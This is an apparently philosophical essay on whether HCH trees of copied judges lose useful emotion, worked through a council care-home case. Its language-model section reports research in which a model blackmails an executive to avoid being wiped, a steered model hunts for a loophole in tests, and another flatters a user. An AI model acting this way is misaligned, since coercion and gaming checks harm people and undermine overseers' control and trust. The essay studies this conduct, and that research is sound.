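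Some of the pressure would come from outside the tree. The residents have written letters, perhaps with help from staff who fear for their jobs. The people whom screening would save can't write, because they don't know who they are. Reports of feeling would therefore tend to favour the home unless Hugh also asked a copy to imagine a late diagnosis and report its feelings. A bare rating is safer here than a moving paragraph, which may upset Hugh and lead him to count his own distress on top of the copy's.

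### Taking a copy's word for it

Suppose the reports are honest and nobody has counted anything twice. Hugh feels little himself, but he reads that a copy of him became furious over the fourth letter. Many philosophers would hesitate to let him change his verdict on that basis. Alison Hills argued in a 2009 paper on moral testimony that people should usually make up their own minds on moral questions, even when someone reliable could tell them the answer. She thinks that deferring can bring knowledge without understanding.

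A common worry about moral testimony is that people often can't tell who has good moral judgement. This hardly arises in HCH, because Hugh knows that the copy's judgement is exactly as good as his own and that the copy has read something he hasn't. He is like a man who finds his old diary entry about a visit to the home. The man no longer feels what he felt that day, but it would be odd for him to ignore the entry on the grounds that someone else might as well have written it.

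The copy also told Hugh only about his own fury at the letter, not that the closure is wrong. Hugh still has to decide what that fury indicates, which is closer to taking advice than to deferring. Hills allows people to take moral advice as long as they assess it for themselves.

Hugh would still have trouble defending his verdict. If someone died because the council didn't fund screening, telling the family "a copy of me was angry" wouldn't explain the decision. He could ask the copy to list reasons for the anger, but Wilson and Schooler's students became worse judges of jam when they listed their reasons, and the copy might settle on whatever is easiest to put into words. Having the copy write down the rating first and the reasons afterwards would be safer.

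Hugh could also read the letter identified in the report, since he has time for one. If it says that the council leader came to the woman's birthday party and told her she would never have to move again, Hugh may become angry too, and he will understand why he is angry.

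## Would weaker feeling make the verdicts worse or better?

Hugh can understand why he is angry without knowing whether his anger has improved his verdict. If he had opened a letter from the widow of a man whose cancer nobody caught in time, he might have become just as angry on behalf of the patients. Some psychologists and philosophers think that people make better decisions on questions like the council's when they feel less. If they are right, the feelings that a tree's nodes lose would mostly have led to mistakes.

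### The girl on the waiting list

The psychologist Paul Bloom is probably the best-known of these critics. In *Against Empathy* (2014), he uses "empathy" to mean putting yourself in another person's shoes and feeling her pain, and he thinks it is a poor guide to helping people. One of his examples is Baby Jessica, a child who became trapped in a well. *Empathy Is a Moral Force* (Zaki 2017) recounts that people who followed her story on television gave hundreds of thousands of dollars and ignored countless others who were suffering. More generally, Small (2010) notes that when some victims arouse far more sympathy than others, scarce resources help fewer people than they could. A critic might describe the council's choice in the same way, comparing the 12 residents to Baby Jessica and the patients to the people the donors ignored.

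Jesse Prinz, who thinks moral judgement depends on emotions other than empathy, adds that empathy is easy to manipulate. *Not By Empathy Alone*, a collection of extracts from one of his papers, mentions mock trials in which jurors recommended harsher sentences if the victim seemed sad and lighter ones if the defendant did. A resident who writes a moving letter could similarly sway Hugh more than one who can't write, though both would lose their homes.

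*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment that Bloom and Prinz both cite. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fatally ill child on a waiting list for treatment that would make her more comfortable. The experimenters told some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how she felt. Everyone then had the chance to move her up the list. Bloom stressed in a 2016 talk at the Carnegie Council that the children ahead of her had waited longer and were in even more desperate need. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those told to imagine her feelings.

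Batson and colleagues see this as a conflict between empathy and justice, but leaving the list alone probably also relieved the most suffering, because other children needed the treatment more. In the council's case, keeping a promise to people who relied on it conflicts with choosing the larger total. So we can't tell from the experiment which of these a Hugh who felt less would fall back on.

Their other experiment gives a reason to worry less about feeling in a tree. Participants assigned two workers to a better and a worse task, and some of them first learned about one worker's troubles in a way that aroused empathy. Those who then favoured this worker still agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy had changed what they did, but apparently not what they thought was right. A node only writes down what it thinks is right, so if these participants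 are typical, a node that felt very sorry for the residents might still give an impartial answer.

The *Yale Alumni Magazine* quoted Bloom's view that good people probably owe more to "distanced feelings of compassion and kindness", and to intelligence, fairness and self-control, than to sharing others' pain. But the feeling that Batson aroused was closer to compassion than to shared pain. His *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), written for the National Humanities Center, defines empathic concern as emotion felt for someone in need, including sympathy, compassion and tenderness. If that feeling moved Sheri up the list, compassion can be unfair too. Bloom could answer that distance keeps compassion fair. An HCH node is about as distant as anyone could be, so it might suit him very well if it can still feel some compassion.

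### By hand or by switch

Peter Singer and Joshua Greene make a broader argument that applies to many of the emotional reactions behind people's judgements about rights and duties. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, draws on Greene's brain scans to explain why the footbridge and the switch feel so different. He argues that for most of human history people could only kill each other at close range, so they evolved strong reactions against doing that but not against hitting a switch that diverts a trolley. Singer thinks we should disregard this difference in feeling, because whether our ancestors could have killed someone in a particular way has no bearing on whether it is wrong.

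Greene later tried to find out which feature of the footbridge case people react to. In his experiments, about 30% of participants approved of pushing the stranger by hand, but about 60% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. His body stops the trolley either way. What seemed to matter was personal force, meaning that the killer's own muscles push the victim. Greene's argument, which he developed in *Moral Tribes* (2013) and in an article the following year, goes roughly like this:

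1. People refuse to push the stranger largely because of an automatic emotional reaction.
2. That reaction depends heavily on whether the harm involves personal force.
3. Whether a harm involves personal force makes no difference to whether it is wrong.
4. So the reaction is a response to something morally irrelevant, and it gives the refusal little support.
5. Deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits doesn't have this fault.
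6. So when the two conflict in such cases, people should trust the reasoning.

Zaki quotes Greene's warning against founding moral principles on "the inflexible operating characteristics of our empathy gizmos". But Greene's argument is about reactions to personal force, and closing a home involves none, so it gives Hugh no reason to distrust his reluctance to close one. To extend the argument to the council, Greene would have to point to some other irrelevant feature that Hugh is reacting to, most obviously that only the residents are identified by name.

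Greene's second argument doesn't depend on finding such a feature. He argues that automatic reactions work well when they have been shaped by our own experience, our culture's or our ancestors'. On a truly new kind of problem they could only be right by luck, so people should reason carefully instead. This seems to apply to only part of the council's question. People have always made and broken promises to those who depend on them, so Hugh's reaction to the promise may be well trained. But his ancestors never had to respond to an estimate of how many early deaths a screening programme would prevent. If he feels nothing when he reads the estimate, that is poor evidence about how much those deaths matter.

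### The premise about personal force

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker points out that premise 3 is a moral claim, which no brain scan can establish. People accept it after thinking about cases and consulting their moral intuitions, as philosophers did before brain scans existed. If the claim is true, premise 1 is unnecessary, because a judgement that responds to something irrelevant is unreliable in that respect whether it came from an emotion or a calculation.

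Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise, but thinks a fairly uncontroversial one can be enough. If researchers found that juries gave black defendants longer sentences for the same crimes, nobody would need a theory of justice to see that the juries were making a mistake. This is a good reply when everyone agrees that the feature affecting the judgment is irrelevant. Hardly anyone thinks a resident's prose style should affect whether she keeps her home. People disagree more about whether it matters that the residents are identifiable, and much of what the council has to decide is whether the promise matters apart from its effects.

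Premise 5 also needs a moral argument to support it. Someone who only adds up years of healthy life won't be distracted by a well-written letter, but he will overlook the promise. If promises matter in themselves, this is as serious a mistake as reacting to something irrelevant. So listing the things that distract a warm tree isn't enough to show that a cool one is more reliable. The argument must also establish which considerations a good judge ought to notice, and people who disagree about the home are likely to disagree about that too.

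### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

A person's feelings can be better than his principles. Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) illustrates this with an example from Mark Twain's novel. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm. He sets out to report Jim and finds that he can't do it. He decides that he is too weak to do the right thing and may as well give up on morality, but he doesn't conclude that slavery is wrong.

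Bennett contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who told his generals that they had to carry out mass murder despite the distress it caused them. On Bennett's reading, Himmler had some human sympathy and let a terrible morality overrule it. Bennett thinks people should keep their principles open to revision and check them when they conflict strongly with their sympathies, though he doesn't think sympathy should always win.

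Hugh's sympathy for the residents might likewise make him check a principle that lets a public body break any promise when the money would do more good elsewhere. But Huck had spent days on a raft with Jim, and Jim's gratitude helped stop him from turning Jim in. If Huck had been a node, he might have received only the question of who owned Jim under Missouri law, and he could have answered it correctly without a struggle.

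In the council case, empathy could help Hugh understand what the residents would lose and notice when one of his principles treats them badly. It could also mislead him, because only one side has written letters. Even if he felt it equally for everyone, more empathy might still favour the home. Three experiments found that empathy made people give more priority to relieving suffering when this conflicted with prolonging life, and the closure would mainly cause distress while the screening would mainly prevent early deaths.

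Zaki thinks critics exaggerate how fixed these biases are. People often avoid empathy because it would be painful or expensive, but they can extend it when they have a reason to. In one of his studies, people who believed they could develop empathy were more willing to make an effort to empathize, especially with people from other groups. So Hugh could deliberately try to feel for a patient he will never be able to name. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compares effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money or careers) and organ donors with other people, and suggests that empathy and reasoning may work together to reduce bias towards one's own group.

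However, Zaki concedes that utilitarian principles are a clearer guide than feeling on questions of broad policy. His defence of empathy mostly concerns individuals, who help more effectively and get more out of helping when they care. A node gets no lasting benefit from having cared. If the council's decision counts as policy, even a defender of empathy like Zaki would not want it to rest mainly on empathy. But the council owes the promise to 12 particular people, not to the public in general, which makes it less clear that the decision is policy.

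### Anger that nobody expects

The experiment with Sheri aroused empathy, not anger, so it provides little evidence about indignation. Prinz thinks anger motivates moral action much more than empathy does. According to the extracts, angry people in economic games will pay significant costs to punish those who fail to cooperate, whereas empathy is only weakly related to helping and stops predicting it when helping requires a large sacrifice. Empathy can even interfere with indignation. Zaki cites research in which members of low-status groups who empathised with people of higher status became less willing to criticise unfair rules. Hugh might likewise feel so sorry for an exhausted council leader that he stops asking whether she may break her word.

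Alison Jaggar's *Love and Knowledge* (1989) explains why anger can reveal an injustice that most people have learned to accept. She uses the term outlaw emotions for feelings that conflict with what a society expects, such as the anger of a person of colour at a racist joke that everybody else finds funny. People harmed by an arrangement are more likely to have such feelings, and may have them before they can say what is wrong. Someone who is alone with the feeling may think she is being unreasonable, but if others share it, they can begin to work out what is causing it. Jaggar doesn't claim that every outlaw emotion is justified.

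The residents are the people most likely to have outlaw emotions. They may be furious that the council keeps writing about "beds" when it means their bedrooms. Hugh has never lived in a home, so he may see nothing wrong with the word, in which case none of his copies will either. Jaggar's argument is therefore a better reason for the tree to find out what angers the residents than for Hugh to have stronger feelings. A node that reported "Four of the letter writers object to being called service users" would be useful even if it didn't understand the objection.

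In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson groups indignation with guilt and with resentment, which we feel when people wrong us. He argues that being open to these feelings is part of treating people as responsible for what they do. He contrasts this with the "objective attitude", in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. He thinks we can take this attitude towards ordinary people for a while, to help us make policy or to escape "the strains of involvement", but doubts that anyone could live like that all the time.

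A node only has to keep up the objective attitude for 15 minutes, and most of the subquestions about the home encourage it. If Hugh feels nothing about the broken promise, he may come to see it as a predictable result of the council running out of money, and stop expecting the council to justify itself. Indignation would keep him asking for a justification. Strawson's argument doesn't show that the council has no justification, though, because people can hold someone responsible and then find that she had a good excuse.

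Anger also makes people look for someone to blame. Prinz cites an experiment in which people angered by films recommended harsher punishments in unrelated cases. He uses it to show how strongly anger motivates people, but it also shows how easily they direct their anger at the wrong target. The government may have cut the council's budget while the leader fought to save the home. An angry Hugh might miss that and recommend keeping the home open partly to teach her a lesson, at the expense of patients who had no part in the decision.

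Some concern for justice may survive without much anger. UChicago News' *Brain scans link concern for justice with reason, not emotion* describes research by Jean Decety's team in which people watched videos, such as one of somebody kicking a beggar's cup away. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about sensitivity to injustice blamed the person more. This sensitivity is presumably fairly stable, so Hugh would take his into the tree with him. But he might not use it there, because he can only respond to an injustice he knows about, and B doesn't know who relied on the promise.

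### Guilt and the telephone calls

The criticisms of empathy hardly apply to guilt, which depends on what you have done, not on how vividly you imagine someone's pain. As Prinz says, guilt makes people want to repair the harm, and expecting to feel guilty makes them avoid causing it. If Hugh expected to feel guilty about the closure, he might ask questions that nobody else in the tree has asked, such as whether the residents could move together, whether the council could compensate the man who gave up his flat, and whether some residents would agree to leave in return for something they want more. The answers would improve the decision whichever option he preferred.

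Guilt can also outlast a correct decision, so Hugh's guilt wouldn't show that he was wrong to close the home. It could still be warranted, because even if closing is right, the council would owe the residents an apology and a good deal of help. A tree whose members felt no guilt might reach the same verdict without mentioning the apology or the help, because the top-level question is only whether to close.

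Prinz's evidence for the power of guilt also suggests how guilt could mislead. In a 1969 experiment, people who believed they had given an innocent person electric shocks made more than three times as many fundraising calls as people who didn't. The calls were for a charity, not for the person they thought they had shocked. Hugh might relieve his guilt by recommending something generous that does little for the residents, such as a memorial garden on the site of the home. He would probably also feel guiltier about closing the home than about leaving the screening unfunded, so he might keep the home open mainly to avoid feeling responsible.

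So the effect depends on which feeling weakens. Less empathy might well improve a verdict when one side has written letters and the other can't, as long as the node keeps enough empathy to understand what the letters describe. There is much less reason to expect that losing indignation or guilt would help. Both have biases, as one reader of the Prinz extracts objected, but they also prompt people to ask what the council has to justify and what it would still owe, which a count of benefits leaves out.

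### Which Hugh should decide?

Another approach is to ask what Hugh himself would think under ideal conditions. On one popular theory of value, what is good relative to you is whatever you would value after an ideal process of reflection, and it is good because you would value it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this idealising subjectivism. HCH doesn't depend on this theory, but Christiano expresses a similar hope when he refers to a person's "enlightened judgment". A large tree of copies is one form the reflection could take.

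The theory seems to imply that a tree should have as much feeling as Hugh has when he reflects ideally. Carlsmith was inclined to accept the theory but came to think that it can't settle questions of this kind. Two of the cases that make it attractive conflict. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Ernesto is trapped by a boulder and can't bring himself to cut off his hand, though he would want to if he could consider it dispassionately. We are supposed to trust Denny when he is moved but Ernesto when he is calm, and Carlsmith asks, "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?"

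Defining the ideal Hugh as the one who knows everything relevant doesn't settle how calm he should be when he weighs the facts. Full knowledge would correct many mistakes, and it might include knowing what it is like to lose a home, but Hugh could have it and still be torn between the residents and the patients. Carlsmith also suspects that a fully informed person would be so different from the original that it is unclear why the original should obey him.

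Another answer is to let the actual Hugh choose. Perhaps he thinks people should make public decisions calmly, so the calm version of him has authority. But he may be unsure about that too, and Carlsmith asks why a person's opinions about how to deliberate should overrule their other opinions. If calm deliberation led Hugh to approve of something he thinks is a betrayal, he could reasonably take that as evidence against deliberating so calmly.

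It doesn't help to ask which version Hugh would choose after ideal reflection. The cool Hugh would probably say that feelings cloud judgement, and the moved Hugh would probably say that you can't judge what you haven't felt. Each would approve of the process that produced him. Carlsmith points out that a brainwashed person can also approve of the process that changed him, so such approval is very weak evidence that the process was good.

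Both versions may reach the same verdict. A designer could check by running two trees, one with short abstract subquestions and one whose nodes read the letters and take their time. If both would keep the home open, nobody needs to decide which has more authority. If they disagree, Carlsmith's view suggests treating them as two advisers. He thinks no ideal self can take the decision away from the person who has to make it, so the councillors would read both answers and choose.

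They could settle part of the disagreement without taking a moral position. If the moved Hugh wrongly believes that most of the residents would die after relocating, or the cool Hugh mistook a polite letter for a contented one, they can discover the mistake and discount the verdict that depended on it. They could also compare how well each version predicts what happens to people after other homes close. But both versions may get all the facts right and still disagree about how to weigh a promise against lives saved.

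Someone who believes in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes would say that at most one of the two verdicts is correct. But to find out which version of Hugh is generally more reliable, she would have to test both on cases where she already knows the answer. The examples in this debate rely on such cases. Bennett's readers side with Huck's sympathy because they already know that slavery is wrong, and Bloom's audience sides against the people who moved Sheri because it already thinks the other children had a better claim. The council asked about the home because people don't have that kind of agreement about it.

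## What changes when the nodes are language models?

If the councillors asked two trees for verdicts, people would do very little of the work in either. Hugh would write some examples, and language models would answer nearly all the subquestions. What a person can feel in 15 minutes would still matter, but mainly because it would shape the example answers that the models learn to copy.

### Copying Hugh's answers

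In iterated amplification, the model learns to imitate Hugh's final answers. Suppose, with made-up figures, that Hugh would judge promises like the council's strongly binding in 70% of cases if he had a month and the whole file, but does so in only 50% when he has 15 minutes and one line of text. A model trained on the hurried answers will end up near 50%, and more examples will only bring it closer to 50%, because nothing in them shows that the figure should be 70%.

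Hugh might regret a hurried answer the next day, but his regret won't correct the model unless somebody changes the training example. The fault could also grow, because in later cycles Hugh reads the model's answers to his subquestions before writing the next batch of examples.

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) acknowledge a similar limit in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*. They trained a small model on moral explanations and verdicts written by larger models. Its accuracy rose, but they warn that the moral reasoning it learns can be no more coherent than that of the larger models.

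However, developers train a model on a huge collection of human text before they train it on Hugh's answers. Much of that text was written by people who were moved by what they described, some of whom spent weeks finding words for what it is like to lose a home. A model trained on it might recognise a betrayal that Hugh would miss in his 15 minutes. The text also includes plenty by people whose feelings led them to hate someone, so training on emotional writing doesn't guarantee good judgement. Training on Hugh's answers would then teach the model to reply as he does, even where it could have recognised more.

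### Vectors for guilt and compassion

Some of what a model learns about emotion from human text seems to survive later training. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and recorded the activity inside the network as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector. The 171 emotions include "compassionate", "guilty" and "indignant".

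The vectors respond to a text's meaning as well as its words. In messages that differed only in how much of a painkiller the writer had taken, the vectors' activity changed as the dose became dangerous. Most of this structure seems to come from the human text the model was first trained on. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors' activity was similar before and after the training that made the model an assistant (a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones), though it had shifted towards gloomier and less excitable emotions.

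There is good evidence that this model represents emotions. That leaves open whether the representations affect its moral answers, and whether it feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues tested what the vectors do by adding or subtracting them while the model was working, a method called steering. In one scenario, the model is handling a company's email when it learns that an executive is about to have the model wiped, and that he is having an affair. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that without steering, the model blackmailed him 22% of the time.

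| Change to the model | How often it blackmails him |
|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| more "desperate" | 72% |
| less "calm" | 66% |
| less "desperate", or more "calm" | 0% |

Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations. In one transcript, it coolly argued that the blackmail was ethically justified. A critic of HCH might expect this from a node that had lost its unease. The critic might also expect adding "calm" to have the same effect, but it stopped the blackmail altogether. Adding "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

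Warmth also had a drawback. When a user believed their paintings predicted the future, the model with more of the "loving" vector told the user they had a profound gift. A node steered this way might accept whatever a resident's letter claimed.

These experiments show that representations of emotion can change what a model does, including whether it does something seriously wrong. They are weaker evidence about moral judgement, because a model trying to avoid being wiped is in a very different position from one advising a council about other people.

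### Does it have to feel anything?

Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels emotions, only that it has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves as a person with the emotion might. Goldenberg and Gross think even this claim goes too far. When a person is afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster, and the change lasts for a while. They argue that Claude's vectors only influence what it writes, as anything else in the conversation would, and may be no more than concepts of emotions.

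Another Anthropic experiment gives some reason to doubt this. The model had to write code to pass a set of tests, and no honest solution could pass them all. In one unsteered run, it reported that a test was probably too strict. In a run steered with more of the "desperate" vector, it examined the tests until it found a loophole. The difference looks like a change in what the model was paying attention to, though it is hard to be sure from transcripts. The steered run also contained no visible sign of desperation. If that is common, asking each node to write a line about what it feels may work less well with models than with people.

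Whether this matters for HCH depends on what feeling contributes to judgement. If a moral judgement is an emotion, as Prinz thinks, a model that feels nothing makes no moral judgements. Its answers only predict the judgements people would make, though the predictions could still be correct. If an emotion is a kind of perception, people may disagree about whether it has to be felt, but a model might detect the same things without feeling anything, as a thermometer measures temperature without feeling warm.

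Treating feeling as evidence requires much less. If the "indignant" vector is active more often when an act is wrong than when it isn't, a designer could read the vector directly as evidence, even if it had no effect on the model's answer and the model felt nothing. Brady's view requires more. He thinks an emotion is useful when it makes someone keep looking, so the vector would have to lead the node to ask another subquestion. Railton's view would require the model to draw on what it has learned about people's lives when it answers. The model has never been through a forced move, though it has read about far more of them than Hugh has.

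Goldenberg and Gross add that a group can have an emotion, for example when a shared threat narrows everyone's attention and speeds up their decisions. An HCH tree seems unlikely to have one, because a node that reacts strongly to a letter can redirect the others only through what it writes to the node above.

### When the text is emotional

Other researchers have added emotion to the case being judged instead of changing the model's internals. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had seven models rate, from 1 to 7, the acceptability of 4,678 debatable situations from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models also rated versions in which the person did the same thing while feeling, for example, joy or remorse. For Qwen-3-8B, a small model, positive emotions raised the average rating by 1.21 points and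 negative ones lowered it by 1.15. The ratings from GPT-5.1, a much more capable model, moved in the same directions by only 0.12 and 0.24 points. Four people who rated 100 of the situations didn't follow this pattern, but four is too few to show how people in general respond.

Unlike the other negative emotions, remorse made the models more lenient. If the council leader wrote that she was closing the home with deep regret, a model might find the closure more acceptable, even though the residents would lose just as much.

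Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. Most of the models were more likely to choose to break the rule when the text vividly described the suffering this would relieve, or when it spelled out the benefits. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect. When 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, it had the smallest effect (8 percentage points), behind vivid suffering (about 10) and the person in need being someone close to them (12). A tree of models might therefore give more weight than a tree of people to a sentence about how many deaths screening would prevent.

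The suffering in these dilemmas was always a reason to break the rule. A moving account of a late diagnosis might therefore make a model more willing to break the promise, but the experiment can't show whether the residents' letters would make the model more willing to keep it.

Sauter and Schirmer increased or removed these effects in one small model by steering it, so a designer might be able to choose how strongly nodes respond to suffering. However, in all 14 models covered by *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), adding a general direction for a favourable stance raised ratings of both moral and non-moral statements. A steered model that became kinder to the residents might therefore just be rating everything more favourably.

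### Copies in conversation

Groups of models rate direct harm as more acceptable than single models do, much as groups of people did in the Munich experiment. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian and colleagues had six models rate dilemmas alone, from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in a group. The odds of a higher rating were about five times as high for Gemma 3, and between two and three and a half times as high for four of the others. For GPT-4.1 they were 1.8 times as high, and the change was reliable only in groups of three.

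Talking changed the copies' ratings, even though they had the same training and so might have had little to teach each other. But the copies in an HCH tree don't hold discussions, and talking didn't reliably change the groups' ratings of impersonal harms, which are more like closing a home than personal harms are.

There is also little sign that the groups changed because they became less emotional. Keshmirian and colleagues measured how emotional and how abstract the copies' arguments were, and neither explained the shift. In five of the six models, groups became more willing to endorse harming someone for the greater good. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups also became more impartial, but most of their figures for individual models have the opposite sign. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall outcome, which is hard to explain if they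 simply cared more about overall outcomes.

### A tendency to say no

Models may have a bias that would help the residents for a bad reason. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which newer models have since replaced. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good, and they had a stronger preference for doing nothing in moral dilemmas. In a second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change the decision. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that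 the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic cases, where people didn't.

If the top question is "Should the council close the home?", both biases favour the residents, since "no" means doing nothing. Further down the tree, the tendency to say no could hurt them. For example, if a node is asked whether the promise binds the council, "no" favours closure. The overall effect would depend on the wording of dozens of subquestions, and whoever wrote them probably wasn't thinking about this.

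A designer could ask each question in both directions and discard answers that contradict each other, but that wouldn't catch conflicts between answers to different questions. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a model that praised a decision to give everyone equal access to library resources because it was fairer. The same model also answered that putting the money into the busiest branches could be justified because more people would benefit. If two nodes gave these answers, only a node above them could notice the conflict.

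### Reasoning in steps

Moral reasoning in HCH proceeds in steps, and Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect of having a single model reason in steps. They gave 12 open models four sets of moral questions with accepted answers. Asking a model to reason first raised its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with asking for the answer alone. Telling it to consider a standard list of human values and the ethics of care, which emphasises empathy and duties to particular people, raised accuracy by 3.7 points. Telling it to reason from first principles raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

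Telling models to think about care worked barely better than just telling them to think, and the method that sounds most detached worked best. This is evidence against the idea that explicit reasoning steps make moral answers worse. But accuracy here means agreement with the accepted answers, and the figures don't show whether the models became more inclined to choose the larger total. A prompt that focused on consequences gave less consistent results than one that asked how each option would affect everyone involved. Unlike most nodes in a tree, each model also saw the whole case at every step.

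### The same file, whole and in pieces

One could test the effect of splitting directly by giving a whole moral case to one model and the same case to a tree of its copies, then comparing the verdicts. A limited search found no such test. The closest result, from *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), is about representations inside a single model. The model's representation of a conflict between two values overlapped only slightly with its representations of those values separately (0.118, compared with 0.044 for unrelated pairs of values). A model may therefore represent a conflict as more than the two values combined, but this doesn't show whether splitting a case would change the verdict.

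A good test might use 200 cases, each with a file about as long as the council's. The larger total should favour acting in half of them and doing nothing in the other half, and "yes" should favour each side equally often. Otherwise, the biases that Cheung and colleagues found could look like an effect of splitting. The same model would then handle every case in three ways:

1. One copy reads the whole file and gives a verdict.
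2. One copy reads the whole file, writes answers to a fixed list of subquestions, and then gives a verdict.
3. Separate copies answer the same subquestions from 400 characters each, and another copy gives a verdict based on their answers.

Any difference between the first two methods would come from working in steps, and any difference between the last two would come from keeping the copies apart and giving them so little to read. Suppose the last two methods disagree on 50 of the 200 cases, and the tree chooses the larger total in 40 of those 50. The tree would then choose the larger total in 30 more cases than the other method, a difference of 15 percentage points. If splitting had no tendency either way, we would expect 25, and chance would almost never produce 40.

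That result alone wouldn't show that missing emotion was responsible, because the separate copies would also be missing facts. Researchers could test this more directly with models than with people. They could measure how active the "compassionate", "guilty" and "indignant" vectors are in the copy that reads everything and in the separate copies. If the vectors were less active in the separate copies, researchers could add the missing activity and see whether the tree's verdicts moved closer to the single copy's. They would also have to try unrelated vectors, in case adding any vector of that size changes the verdicts. If supplying the missing facts moved the verdicts closer but adding the missing activity didn't, missing emotion would probably not be the cause.

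The same cases could test what a model learns from hurried people. One version would train on answers people gave in 15 minutes, and another on answers the same people gave after a week with the whole file. Both would then work as nodes that see only fragments of the file. If the second version still came closer to the verdicts people reach after a week, it might be enough to give people plenty of time to write the training examples, and the nodes could stay quick.
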